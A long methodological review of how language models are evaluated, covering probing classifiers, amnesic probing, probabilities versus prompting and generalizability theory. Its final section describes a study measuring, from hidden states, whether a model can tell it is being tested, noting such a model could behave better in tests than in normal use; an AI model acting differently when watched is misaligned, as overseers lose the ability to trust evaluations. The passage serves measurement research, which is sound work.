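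On tasks closer to meaning, the method also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. For semantic roles, accuracy was 91.9% with ELMo's first layer and 84.4% with a version whose contextual layers had random weights, and the code lengths were 212 and 365 kilobits. For coreference, the accuracies were 92.9% and 90.7%, but the untrained version's code was 27% longer.

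Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. The real part-of-speech tags take 96 kilobits with layer 1 and 115 with layer 2, so layer 1 is better by description length, but Hewitt and Liang found layer 2 more selective. The main reason seems to be that selectivity subtracts the score on a control task, which uses random tags. Those tags take 515 kilobits with layer 1 and 717 with layer 2, so subtracting the code length for the real tags from that for the random tags would favour layer 2 here as well. Researchers have to decide whether a layer should lose credit for making words easy to recognise.

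Code lengths also depend on dataset size. Researchers often report compression, the length without a probe divided by the length with one. In the example, this is 160/50 = 3.2 for A and 160/70 = 2.3 for B. If model B's dataset had another 80 labels at 0.25 bits each, its compression would rise to 320/90 = 3.6. B would then appear better than A, whose dataset is smaller, although B itself had not changed.

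### Comparing curves instead of points

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposes reporting accuracy for a range of probe complexities. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes for a representation form its frontier, a curve showing the best accuracy at each level of complexity.

Suppose a small probe scores 80% on model A and 70% on model B, while a large probe scores 90% on A and 95% on B. A study with small probes would find A ahead by ten points, and one with large probes would find B ahead by five. Both would be correct, because the models' frontiers cross and the ranking depends on the probe. If one frontier is higher at every complexity tested, the ranking holds across that range.

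Using probes from only one end of the range of probe complexity can produce absurd results. With the simplest linear probes, one-hot vectors did better than BERT in all the languages tested, even though a one-hot vector only identifies a word, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. At the other end, searching for the most accurate probe amounts to building the best possible tagger, from which we learn little about the representation.

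The task also affects what a probe's score means. A dictionary that looked up each word's label in the training data reached 86% on English parts of speech and 68% on grammatical relations, which left little room for context to help. Pimentel and colleagues therefore moved to full parsing, in which the probe must find the structure of the whole sentence. They summarised each frontier by its hypervolume, roughly the area under the curve. In English this was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25, slightly below fastText's 0.27.

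A frontier still depends on how researchers measure complexity. For linear probes, *Pareto Probing* uses the size or rank of the weight matrix. For larger networks, it uses how well the probe memorises shuffled labels in its training data. Two frontiers with different complexity scales can't go on the same graph. A hypervolume also depends on the range of complexities included, and a single number doesn't show whether two frontiers cross. Pimentel and colleagues recommend publishing the curves alongside the hypervolume.

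### Baselines and the amount of training data

Studies that use an untrained model as a baseline differ in which parts of it they randomise. Hewitt and Liang, and Voita and Titov, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. Other studies reinitialise the whole network, which also removes anything the word vectors had learned. A ten-point lead over one kind of baseline therefore isn't equivalent to the same lead over the other.

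A single random network may also be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a pretrained model with many randomised copies. When probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, every layer of BERT easily beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised models. Beating chance on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned about sentiment, though the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about it. A probe that merely recognises words such as "awful" could do well even with a random network.

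*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains three baseline probes: one on shuffled labels, one on hidden states compressed by a random projection, and one on short character sequences from the text alone. The third is especially informative for claims about meaning, because a probe on hidden states that can't beat it may only be using the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) observes that studies which test models against simple baselines tend to choose the baselines case by case and report raw differences. These differences are hard to compare when the baselines leave different amounts of room for improvement, as with PropBank and FrameNet in Kuznetsov and Gurevych's experiments.

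The number of examples used to train a probe can also create or remove a difference between models. Hewitt and Liang describe a study by Zhang and Bowman in which an untrained model almost matched trained ones at part-of-speech tagging. The trained models did clearly better when the probe had less training data. Hewitt and Liang also reduced their own training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and 400. This made part-of-speech probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, but it greatly reduced accuracy for probes that find the word each word depends on. No single training size is right for every property, but studies that compare models on the same property should use the same size.

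### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a perfectly controlled probe shows only that information is available. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property was always the same and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property afterwards.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing information from BERT and measuring the effect on its word predictions. Their method trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions that the probe relies on, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. If w is a direction of length 1, removing it from a vector h gives

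h′ = h − (h · w) w

Removing directions can damage a model no matter what the directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for the last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After random removal |
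|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can detect information that a model doesn't seem to need for word prediction. The clearest example is where a phrase starts. A probe identified this in BERT with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the same answer, but removing the information did not make BERT's word prediction worse. BERT may use it in earlier layers, but doesn't seem to need it in the final one. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation (0.09) between probe accuracy and importance across six properties. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the phrase-start result is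 stronger evidence.

The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 dimensions destroys most of the vector and random removal did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) re-ran the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than the targeted method for both grammatical relations and the 45 tags. The re-run needed 765 projections for the tags, compared with 585 in the original study, which may explain why the result for the tags changed.

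Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise methods that remove only about one direction per label. Removing the 45 tags lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to between 65% and 71%, while random removal had almost no effect. Removing grammatical relations lowered it to between 79% and 87%. So BERT uses both properties, but far less than the original drops of more than 80 points suggested.

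The removal method can change where a property seems to matter. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the two precise methods, found that removing part-of-speech information had the largest effect at layer 11 of BERT. With the older method, which removed 360 dimensions, the effect peaked at layer 6. Probes extract parts of speech most easily from layers before layer 11. Two studies could therefore report different layers for the same property because one measured where it is easy to extract and the other measured where removing it changes the output.

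How easily a probe can extract a property may still be related to whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when the property had a shorter description length. Whether behavioural tests agree with probe scores is a separate question.

### Could researchers do without a training set?

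Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, propose using indicator tasks to avoid the problem. These tasks test vectors directly, without training a classifier. Most use similarities between vectors, much like the word similarity tests discussed earlier.

Levy and colleagues used an erasure method to remove gender bias from BERT's vectors. A linear probe's accuracy at separating masculine-biased words from feminine-biased ones fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, about chance. But the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

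The contrast is partly built into the design. Levy and colleagues labelled words as masculine or feminine by their position along a single "gender direction" in the original vectors, so a linear probe was bound to do almost perfectly before the erasure and fail after it, because the method removes linear information.

Their second experiment compared two ways of removing grammatical features such as tense. The indicator was an odd-one-out test with sets such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", in which "strolling" has a different grammatical form and "bumped" a different kind of meaning. In English, the probe's average F1 was 46.4 after the first method and 64.2 after the second, so the first seemed to remove more. But after the first method, the word whose vector stood out was the grammatical outlier in 20.2% of sets, up from 9.4% before any removal. After the second method,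 that figure was 3.6%, and the word that stood out was the outlier in meaning more often than before removal.

Indicators avoid the problem of memorised training labels, but their results still depend on how researchers choose to measure. For example, the odd-one-out test uses cosine similarity, which a few dominant dimensions could distort. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that an absolute indicator score is as hard to interpret as a probe's, and that indicators may miss information that a linear probe can separate. They recommend reporting both indicator and probe scores.

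### When two probe scores are comparable

To compare how easily two models' vectors reveal a property, studies need the same label definitions, test items, number of training examples and rule for extracting the vectors. They also need the same family of probes and an equally thorough search for good settings. The same probe design isn't quite enough if the vectors differ in length. A linear probe for 45 tags has 34,560 weights when the vectors have 768 entries and 184,320 when they have 4,096, so the probe on the longer vectors may be able to memorise more. A control task or a frontier can show this, but only if both studies assign the random labels or measure complexity in the same way.

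If the studies used different probes, overlapping frontiers on a common scale can still support a ranking of the models. If they used different datasets, each model's lead over an untrained copy is more informative than its raw accuracy, but the size of the lead also depends on how hard the labels are to predict. Comparing claims about whether models use the information requires interventions with the same removal method and a matching random control.

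Small differences between scores are hard to interpret even when two studies use nearly the same setup. Voita and Titov built on Hewitt and Liang's code and used the same data and ELMo model. With the same large probe, they report 97.5% for layer 1, while Hewitt and Liang report 97.3%. Voita and Titov note that they used the test set, while Hewitt and Liang used the development set. In Voita and Titov's own results, layers 1 and 2 also differ by 0.2 points, and changing the probe's random seed reversed the order of those layers.

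## Whether probing, probabilities and prompting agree

Probes, probability scores and prompted questions are all supposed to measure what a language model has learned. If they do, they should give similar results for the same model on the same sentences. Several research groups have checked this by comparing two or more of the methods.

### Reading probabilities or asking a question

Most later work starts from the comparison in Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To test subject-verb agreement after "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the model's probabilities for "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the phrase in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the answer. If prompting recovered the model's predictions perfectly,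 the two methods would give identical results.

Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. One task measured semantic plausibility with 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Across the tasks, probabilities read directly from the models nearly always did as well as prompts or better. The two methods agreed less as the prompts moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

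*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) extended this to base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters. In the hardest items, two people swap roles, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The table shows Mistral's accuracy on these items.

| Method | Chance | Base | Instruction-tuned |
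|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Prompt: which of the two is more plausible? | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Prompt: is this plausible? (with a definition) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prompt: rate from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Prompt: is this plausible? (no definition) | 25% | 14% | 46% |

Instruction tuning lowered Mistral's accuracy by 9 points when measured by probabilities and raised it by 21 points when measured with the best prompt. Two papers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about tuning from the same pair of models. Falcon and MPT scored at chance with every prompt, yet they gave the plausible sentence the higher probability in 71% to 79% of these pairs. Kauf and colleagues recommend probabilities as the more dependable measure, which is fair for these models, though a good prompt can do better, as it did with the tuned Mistral.

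Prompting compares better with probability measurements in newer and larger models. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on about 1,050 pairs of sentences, mostly about grammar. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when measured by probability, and larger ones did better when prompted.

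Both methods were highly accurate, but they often failed on different items, and Cohen's kappa between them was only about 0.25. If each method got 90% of the pairs right, for example, and kappa compared right and wrong answers, the methods would both be right or both be wrong on about 87% of the pairs, but they would share only a third of each method's errors.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from another seed. The researchers found no such advantage, although answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones.

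### When prompts win

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, October 2026) makes the comparison on meaning, using sentences whose meaning changes with emphasis. Suppose Mary gave her teacher and a friend one book each, and nothing else. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, each with a context that makes one version better, and tested 17 instruction-tuned Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters.

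Probabilities scored above chance for every model and beat prompting in the small ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which of the two sentences was better scored much higher than comparing probabilities, and the largest model reached 95.3%. All of these models are well below the 70 billion parameters at which Song and colleagues found prompting did better, so there is no fixed size at which prompting starts to beat probabilities.

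Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted. Both sentences in a pair are therefore improbable for reasons unrelated to meaning, which makes their probabilities a noisier guide. Prompting avoids this because the sentences are part of the input. To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more for probabilities than for the forced choice, even after adjusting for their different starting points. The forced choice was significantly better in 12 of 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5 with the usual markers.

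This is good evidence because only the markers changed. Presenting both sentences together probably helps too, since performance on prompts that asked about one sentence at a time fell to roughly chance with the random symbols.

Another weakness of probabilities is surface-form competition, which Katz (2026) describes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*. This happens when a model divides its probability among several ways of writing one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". A wrong answer with only one common spelling can then get a higher probability than any single spelling of the right answer.

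### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

The most direct test so far is evidence from syntax. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained three kinds of probe on 32 models to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They then asked whether models with better probe scores also did better on the BLiMP sentence pairs. They fitted

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

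β₁ was 0.133 and not significant (p = 0.117) for the most widely used of the three probes, and zero for another. Of BLiMP's 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement ("themselves" or "herself") showed a significant link. Even that link may be a coincidence, because a control probe for similarities between context-free word vectors also predicted one of the grammatical phenomena.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict performance at all, but 32 models are too few to support such a strong claim. The fit for the first probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

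Their comparison of single sentences is more convincing. For four difficult sets of pairs, they checked whether the probe found the one link that matters, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes differed on about 40% to 60% of items for most models, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin flips.

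The probes' own weaknesses may explain some of this. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that such probes do worse on links that join distant words or are deeply embedded, but that word predictability makes no difference. A probe could therefore miss a link that the model handles correctly.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) makes probing and probabilities easier to compare by scoring both on the same sentence pairs in the same way. The probe is a single direction, the average vector of grammatical sentences minus the average vector of ungrammatical ones. A pair counts as correct if the grammatical sentence lies further along that direction. Across 25 models, the probe ranged from 13.4 points worse than probabilities to 6.9 points better, and did relatively better in larger models. The probe did better on some phenomena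 in nearly every model, while probabilities did better on others.

The probe detected more than probability. When Li and Kim trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. They suggest that grammatical information in the vectors doesn't always reach the output probabilities. But they took the vector at the final punctuation mark, which a decoder computes only after it has assigned a probability to every word. Information that first appears in that vector can't affect the sentence's probability. The probe tests whether the vector reflects an error already in the input, while the sentence's probability depends on how likely the model rated the error before processing it.

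### Two kinds of analogy

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probing with prompting on two tasks. In the narrative task, a model must find stories that illustrate the same proverb. In the rhetorical task, it must find phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". The score is mean average precision (MAP), which is 1 if every true match ranks above every other candidate. If there is one true match and it ranks third, that item scores 1/3.

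| Method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Prompted Llama 3 (1B and 8B) | 0.17–0.18 | 0.35 |
| Prompted GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Prompted Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On the rhetorical task, the probe scored 0.93 and prompting scored 0.18, but part of this gap may come from a cue that the prompts lacked. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. McGovern and colleagues shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove this cue, but the vectors may still reflect where a phrase stood in the sermon. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the model contains information that prompting fails to elicit. A fair comparison would train and test the probe on candidates at matched distances.

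The narrative scores are also weak evidence that probing and prompting agree. The prompted Llama models ranked a true match above a false one in 45% to 49% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. A probe that also scores 0.35 may be close to chance too. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus can solve the task from a prompt, but nobody outside the companies can probe those models to see whether the two methods agree at higher scores.

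### Probing benchmarks and leaderboards

The Holmes benchmark ranks models by probing, and Waldis and colleagues compared its rankings with those from prompted benchmarks. One was OpenLLM, a leaderboard of open models on tasks such as exam questions and school mathematics. The rankings correlated at a Kendall's τ of 0.775 for Holmes's reasoning tasks, 0.653 for morphology, and between 0.547 and 0.580 for syntax, semantics and discourse. If there are no ties, two rankings order (1 + τ)/2 of all model pairs the same way, which is 89% for reasoning and 77% to 79% for syntax, semantics and discourse.

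These correlations don't show that linguistic knowledge causes better exam results, because larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, and that alone would produce some correlation.

The second comparison used BLiMP tasks that appear both in Holmes and, as prompts, in HELM, another large benchmark. Here τ was 0.05, so the two rankings ordered little more than half of the pairs of models the same way. Most of the prompted scores were below chance, which makes the prompted ranking mostly noise. Waldis and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that prompting can't replace probing, but HELM's prompts didn't work for these models, so the comparison can't show how probing compares with prompts that do.

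### Disagreement within one family

Two methods can also disagree when they belong to the same family or are meant to measure the same thing. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. One uses the probability of the answer, one trains a classifier on hidden states, and the other four prompt the model, for instance to state its confidence or to choose "none of the above" if unsure.

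Agreement was lowest, at 7% of questions, between stated confidence and "none of the above" when they were applied to Mistral on a test of everyday common sense. The same two methods agreed on 54% of exam questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to very different rejection rates. If one method classifies almost every question as known to the model and another classifies almost every question as unknown, they will nearly always disagree, even if both would rank the questions in the same order from best known to least known. Comparing those rankings would show how much of the disagreement is only due to different thresholds.

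The measure of consistency matters too. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the "none of the above" method kept the same verdict for Mistral on 93% of exam questions. Their main index was only 0.39. It is the harmonic mean of two overlaps:

consistency = 2ar / (a + r)

Here a is the number of questions accepted both times divided by the number accepted at least once, and r is the same ratio for rejected questions. The values were 0.93 for a and 0.25 for r. The method rejected few questions, so a few changes were enough to make r small. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only a would make the method look much more consistent than one that reported only r.

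Shuffling can also change the model's answer. Mistral gave the same answer to only 66% of the questions that the probability method accepted both times. Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from the model rather than the method used to assess it.

Faulty wording is another cause. MLAMA, a test of factual knowledge in 53 languages, inserts names into translated templates without adjusting the grammar. The Russian template for "was born in" has a masculine verb, which is wrong for a woman such as Sofya Kovalevskaya. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) replaced the templates with sentences translated whole by Google Translate and counted how often Llama-2-7B gave the correct answer the highest probability.

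| Language | Template | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |

The facts and the model are the same in both columns, so the templates understated what the model had learned in three of the four languages. Because the effect differs between languages, a gap between two languages on MLAMA may partly reflect how well the templates fit each language's grammar.

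### Three explanations for a mismatch

When two methods disagree about a model, at least one may be inaccurate, the model may contain information it doesn't use, or the methods may measure different abilities. These explanations predict different results in further experiments.

Random measurement error limits how closely two methods can agree. A standard formula from psychology is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

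where reliability is a method's correlation with a repetition of itself, for example with a reworded prompt. With reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.81, two methods that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at only 0.63. If error is the cause, agreement should rise as researchers average over more prompts and items. Song and colleagues used eight prompts, so one useful check would be whether the prompts agree with each other much better than they agree with the probabilities. Averaging won't remove a systematic fault such as MLAMA's templates, which researchers have to correct and then retest.

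If the model doesn't use the information, a probe should still find it, but changing it should not affect the output. The removal experiments by Elazar and colleagues, described earlier, are one way to check this. Agarwal and colleagues ran no such interventions, so their results don't show whether the information is unused or the probe is poor.

If probabilities and prompts measure different abilities, they should disagree even when both methods are reliable, and some changes to the test should affect one method more than the other. Pasternak's random symbols did affect one more than the other. Pasternak suggests that probabilities measure something like production and prompts something like comprehension. The experiment fits that idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that unusual formatting just adds noise to probabilities. To decide between them, researchers could test whether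 probabilities predict the mistakes a model makes in its own writing while prompted judgements predict how well it understands a text.

### Competence and behaviour

Waldis and colleagues argue that probing isolates linguistic competence, the underlying knowledge of a language, from skills such as following instructions. Probing does remove the need for the model to understand a question, which matters for base models and small models. But its results also depend on the layer, the probe and the probe's training data. Waldis and colleagues point out that their scores varied by only 0.02 between random seeds, whereas other researchers found that scores varied by 0.07 between paraphrased prompts. This comparison favours probing, because a paraphrase changes the test and a new seed hardly does. Changing the layer would be closer to paraphrasing a prompt, and in Vulić and colleagues' experiments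 it moved word similarity scores by up to 0.15.

The opposite view is that only behaviour counts. Hu and Levy discuss a version by the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People can often correct a grammatical slip if they have more time. Hu and Levy take Katzir to mean that extra time doesn't help a model, because its parameters and the preceding text determine its prediction. They reply that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or when they can write out their reasoning first.

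Anyone who takes the behavioural view also has to specify which behaviour counts. The tuned Mistral scored 84% with one prompt and 50% with another on the same sentences, and both scores reflect its behaviour equally. The best way to predict how a model will perform in an application is to test it on a range of prompts like those its users will write, and a probe score adds little. Prompts are a poor guide to what a model represents unless the model does well on them, because failure has too many possible causes.

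Some of the dispute is about what "competence" means. Waldis and colleagues look for it in a model's hidden states, while Hu and Levy suggest that, if the term applies to language models at all, it fits the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model could have competence in one sense but not the other. Researchers can also lose access to the probabilities. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI removed the option to get the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

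## How much of a score comes from the model and how much from the setup

When Zhou and colleagues added a list of word senses to their prompt, Mistral's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.5%, while Llama 3's rose from 67.0% to 83.5%. Analysis of variance divides the variation in such scores into shares due to the model, the prompt and the way the two combine.

The mean of the four scores is 71.25. Llama 3 averages 4 points more than that and Mistral 4 points less. The prompt with the list averages 1.25 points more and the one without it 1.25 points less. If these effects were additive, Mistral would score 71.25 − 4 − 1.25 = 66 without the list, but it scored 73. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 7 points. These differences are the interaction between model and prompt. Squaring each effect and summing over the four scores gives 64 for the model, 6.25 for the prompt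 and 196 for the interaction.

The table shows these numbers as percentages. The second row repeats the calculation for the four sentence similarity methods that Gao and colleagues scored under two averaging rules.

| Scores | Model or method | Setup | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and Llama 3, two prompts | 24% | 2% | 74% |
| Four sentence similarity methods, two averaging rules | 91% | 2% | 7% |

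Mistral and Llama 3, two of a set of six models, are an extreme case because their order happened to reverse. In the second row, the methods have a large share because SimCSE and Sentence-BERT score far above the two whitening methods under either rule. The whitening methods still swap places, so close comparisons can be unreliable even when the model has a large share. With one score per combination, the interaction also includes any random error.

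*SafetyRepro* (2026), an analysis of safety benchmarks, summarises the influence of the setup as a ratio. It divides the separate effects of the prompt template, the number of examples and the way the model picks its words by the effect of the model. For Mistral and Llama 3, the ratio for the prompt is only 0.1. Readers also need the interaction between prompt and model, which *SafetyRepro* lists in a separate column, because a change of prompt can reorder models only through that interaction.

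### Generalizability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to find out how much a measurement depends on how it was taken. A student's essay mark, for example, depends partly on the marker and the topic. The student is the object of measurement, and the marker and topic are facets, which are choices that could have been different. In tests of language models, the object is usually the model, and the facets can include prompts, test items, layers and ways of pooling vectors.

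Separating the effects requires a crossed design, in which every model receives every prompt with every item. If each model had its own prompt, nobody could tell a good model from an easy prompt. In a crossed design, each score is a sum:

score = mean + model + prompt + item + model×prompt + model×item + prompt×item + residual

Each term after the mean has a variance, known as its variance component. For ranking models, the prompt, item and prompt×item terms cancel out, because they raise or lower every model's score equally. The terms that involve the model don't cancel, and they determine the generalizability coefficient:

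Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mp)/n_p + σ²(mi)/n_i + σ²(res)/(n_p × n_i)]

Here m, p and i stand for model, prompt and item, "res" is the residual, and n_p and n_i are the numbers of prompts and items in the average. The coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. Researchers often aim for 0.8.

Suppose the variance components are 10 for the model, 20 for model×prompt, 50 for model×item and 200 for the residual.

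| Prompts | Items | Answers per model | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 / (10 + 20 + 0.5 + 2) | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 / (10 + 20 + 0.05 + 0.2) | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 / (10 + 2 + 5 + 2) | 0.53 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 / (10 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.2) | 0.79 |

With one prompt, using ten times as many items raises the coefficient only from 0.31 to 0.33, and adding more can never raise it above 10/30. Using ten prompts instead raises it to 0.79. Even 100 answers spread over ten prompts give a more reliable ranking than 1,000 answers to one prompt.

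A claim about a model's absolute score, such as "this model gets 65%", needs a stricter coefficient, Φ, because an easy prompt raises scores even if it doesn't change the ranking. Φ adds the prompt, item and prompt×item components to the denominator. If these are 15, 100 and 50, the coefficient for one prompt and 100 items falls from 0.31 to 0.20.

### Samples that researchers treat as fixed

The choice between one prompt and ten resembles a problem the psychologist Herbert Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his argument. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher draws a random list of words in which the nouns happen to be easy, tests many people, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another draws a different list and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both could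 get the same results again with new participants, because each advantage comes from the particular words on the list rather than from a general difference between nouns and verbs.

The mistake is to treat a sample of words as fixed, as if they were the only words of interest. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, false positives can occur at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends multilevel models instead of the traditional separate tests for participants and words. The regression by Graichen and colleagues is a multilevel model.

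Sellam and colleagues studied gender bias in BERT using 60 occupations. If they had treated those occupations as fixed, a difference between two training methods would have looked significant when it wasn't.

The prompts in a study are also a sample of the many ways to ask a question. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how often a word appeared in a list of 20. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list, and 76.2% when the list came first. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the usual margin of error is about 4 points. That margin covers only the random choice of lists, not the choice of prompt, which changed the score by 28 points.

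Treating the prompt as fixed moves the model×prompt component into the coefficient's numerator. With the invented components, one prompt and 100 items, this changes the result from 10/32.5 = 0.31 to 30/32.5 = 0.92. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, describes the same shift for its two writing tasks. Both values are correct, but 0.92 describes how well a ranking would hold up with new items and the same prompt, while 0.31 describes how well it would hold up with a new prompt too. A paper that says one model understands word senses better than another needs evidence that the ranking holds up with both new items and new prompts.

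### Why repetition can stop helping

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured sources of variance on five tasks. Two used BERT, one to classify sentiment and the other to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The others involved images or protein fragments. The researchers varied one source at a time and repeated training 200 times for each random step, such as choosing the starting parameters.

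Drawing a different sample of data caused the most variance in scores. Changing the random starting parameters generally caused less than half as much. Searching again for good training settings, such as the learning rate, caused about as much variance as changing the starting parameters, though researchers rarely repeat this search.

Runs that share a fixed choice have correlated errors. If σ² is the variance of one run and r is the average correlation between runs, the variance of an average over k runs is

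σ²/k + r σ² (k − 1)/k

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches rσ². With r = 0.5, the average of 100 runs has a variance of 0.505σ², about the same as the 0.5σ² from two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar result on real tasks: averaging 100 runs that differed only in their starting parameters reduced the variance no more than averaging about two fully independent runs. Answers to a single prompt are correlated in the same way, because they all contain the same model×prompt effect.

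These experiments used systems trained for a task, so the effect sizes may not apply to frozen vectors. But the formula applies to any average of correlated scores.

### A measurement that changes with its prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied generalizability theory to a score that researchers read from hidden states. The score is meant to show whether a model can tell it is being tested, which matters because such a model could behave better in tests than in normal use.

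Researchers average the hidden states for prompts that announce a test and subtract the average for prompts that describe ordinary use. This gives a direction, much like the one Li and Kim used for grammaticality. The researchers then check how well the direction separates test questions from real user requests in 400 other texts. They measure this with the AUC, the chance that a test question lies further along the direction than a user request. The reported score is the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

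This method doesn't specify how to word the prompts. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs of prompts with identical task texts. The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows three of the pairs, all with the same announcement.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
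|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| a service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| a private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that larger models are more aware of being tested if they used only the first pair, and less aware if they used only the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations range from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

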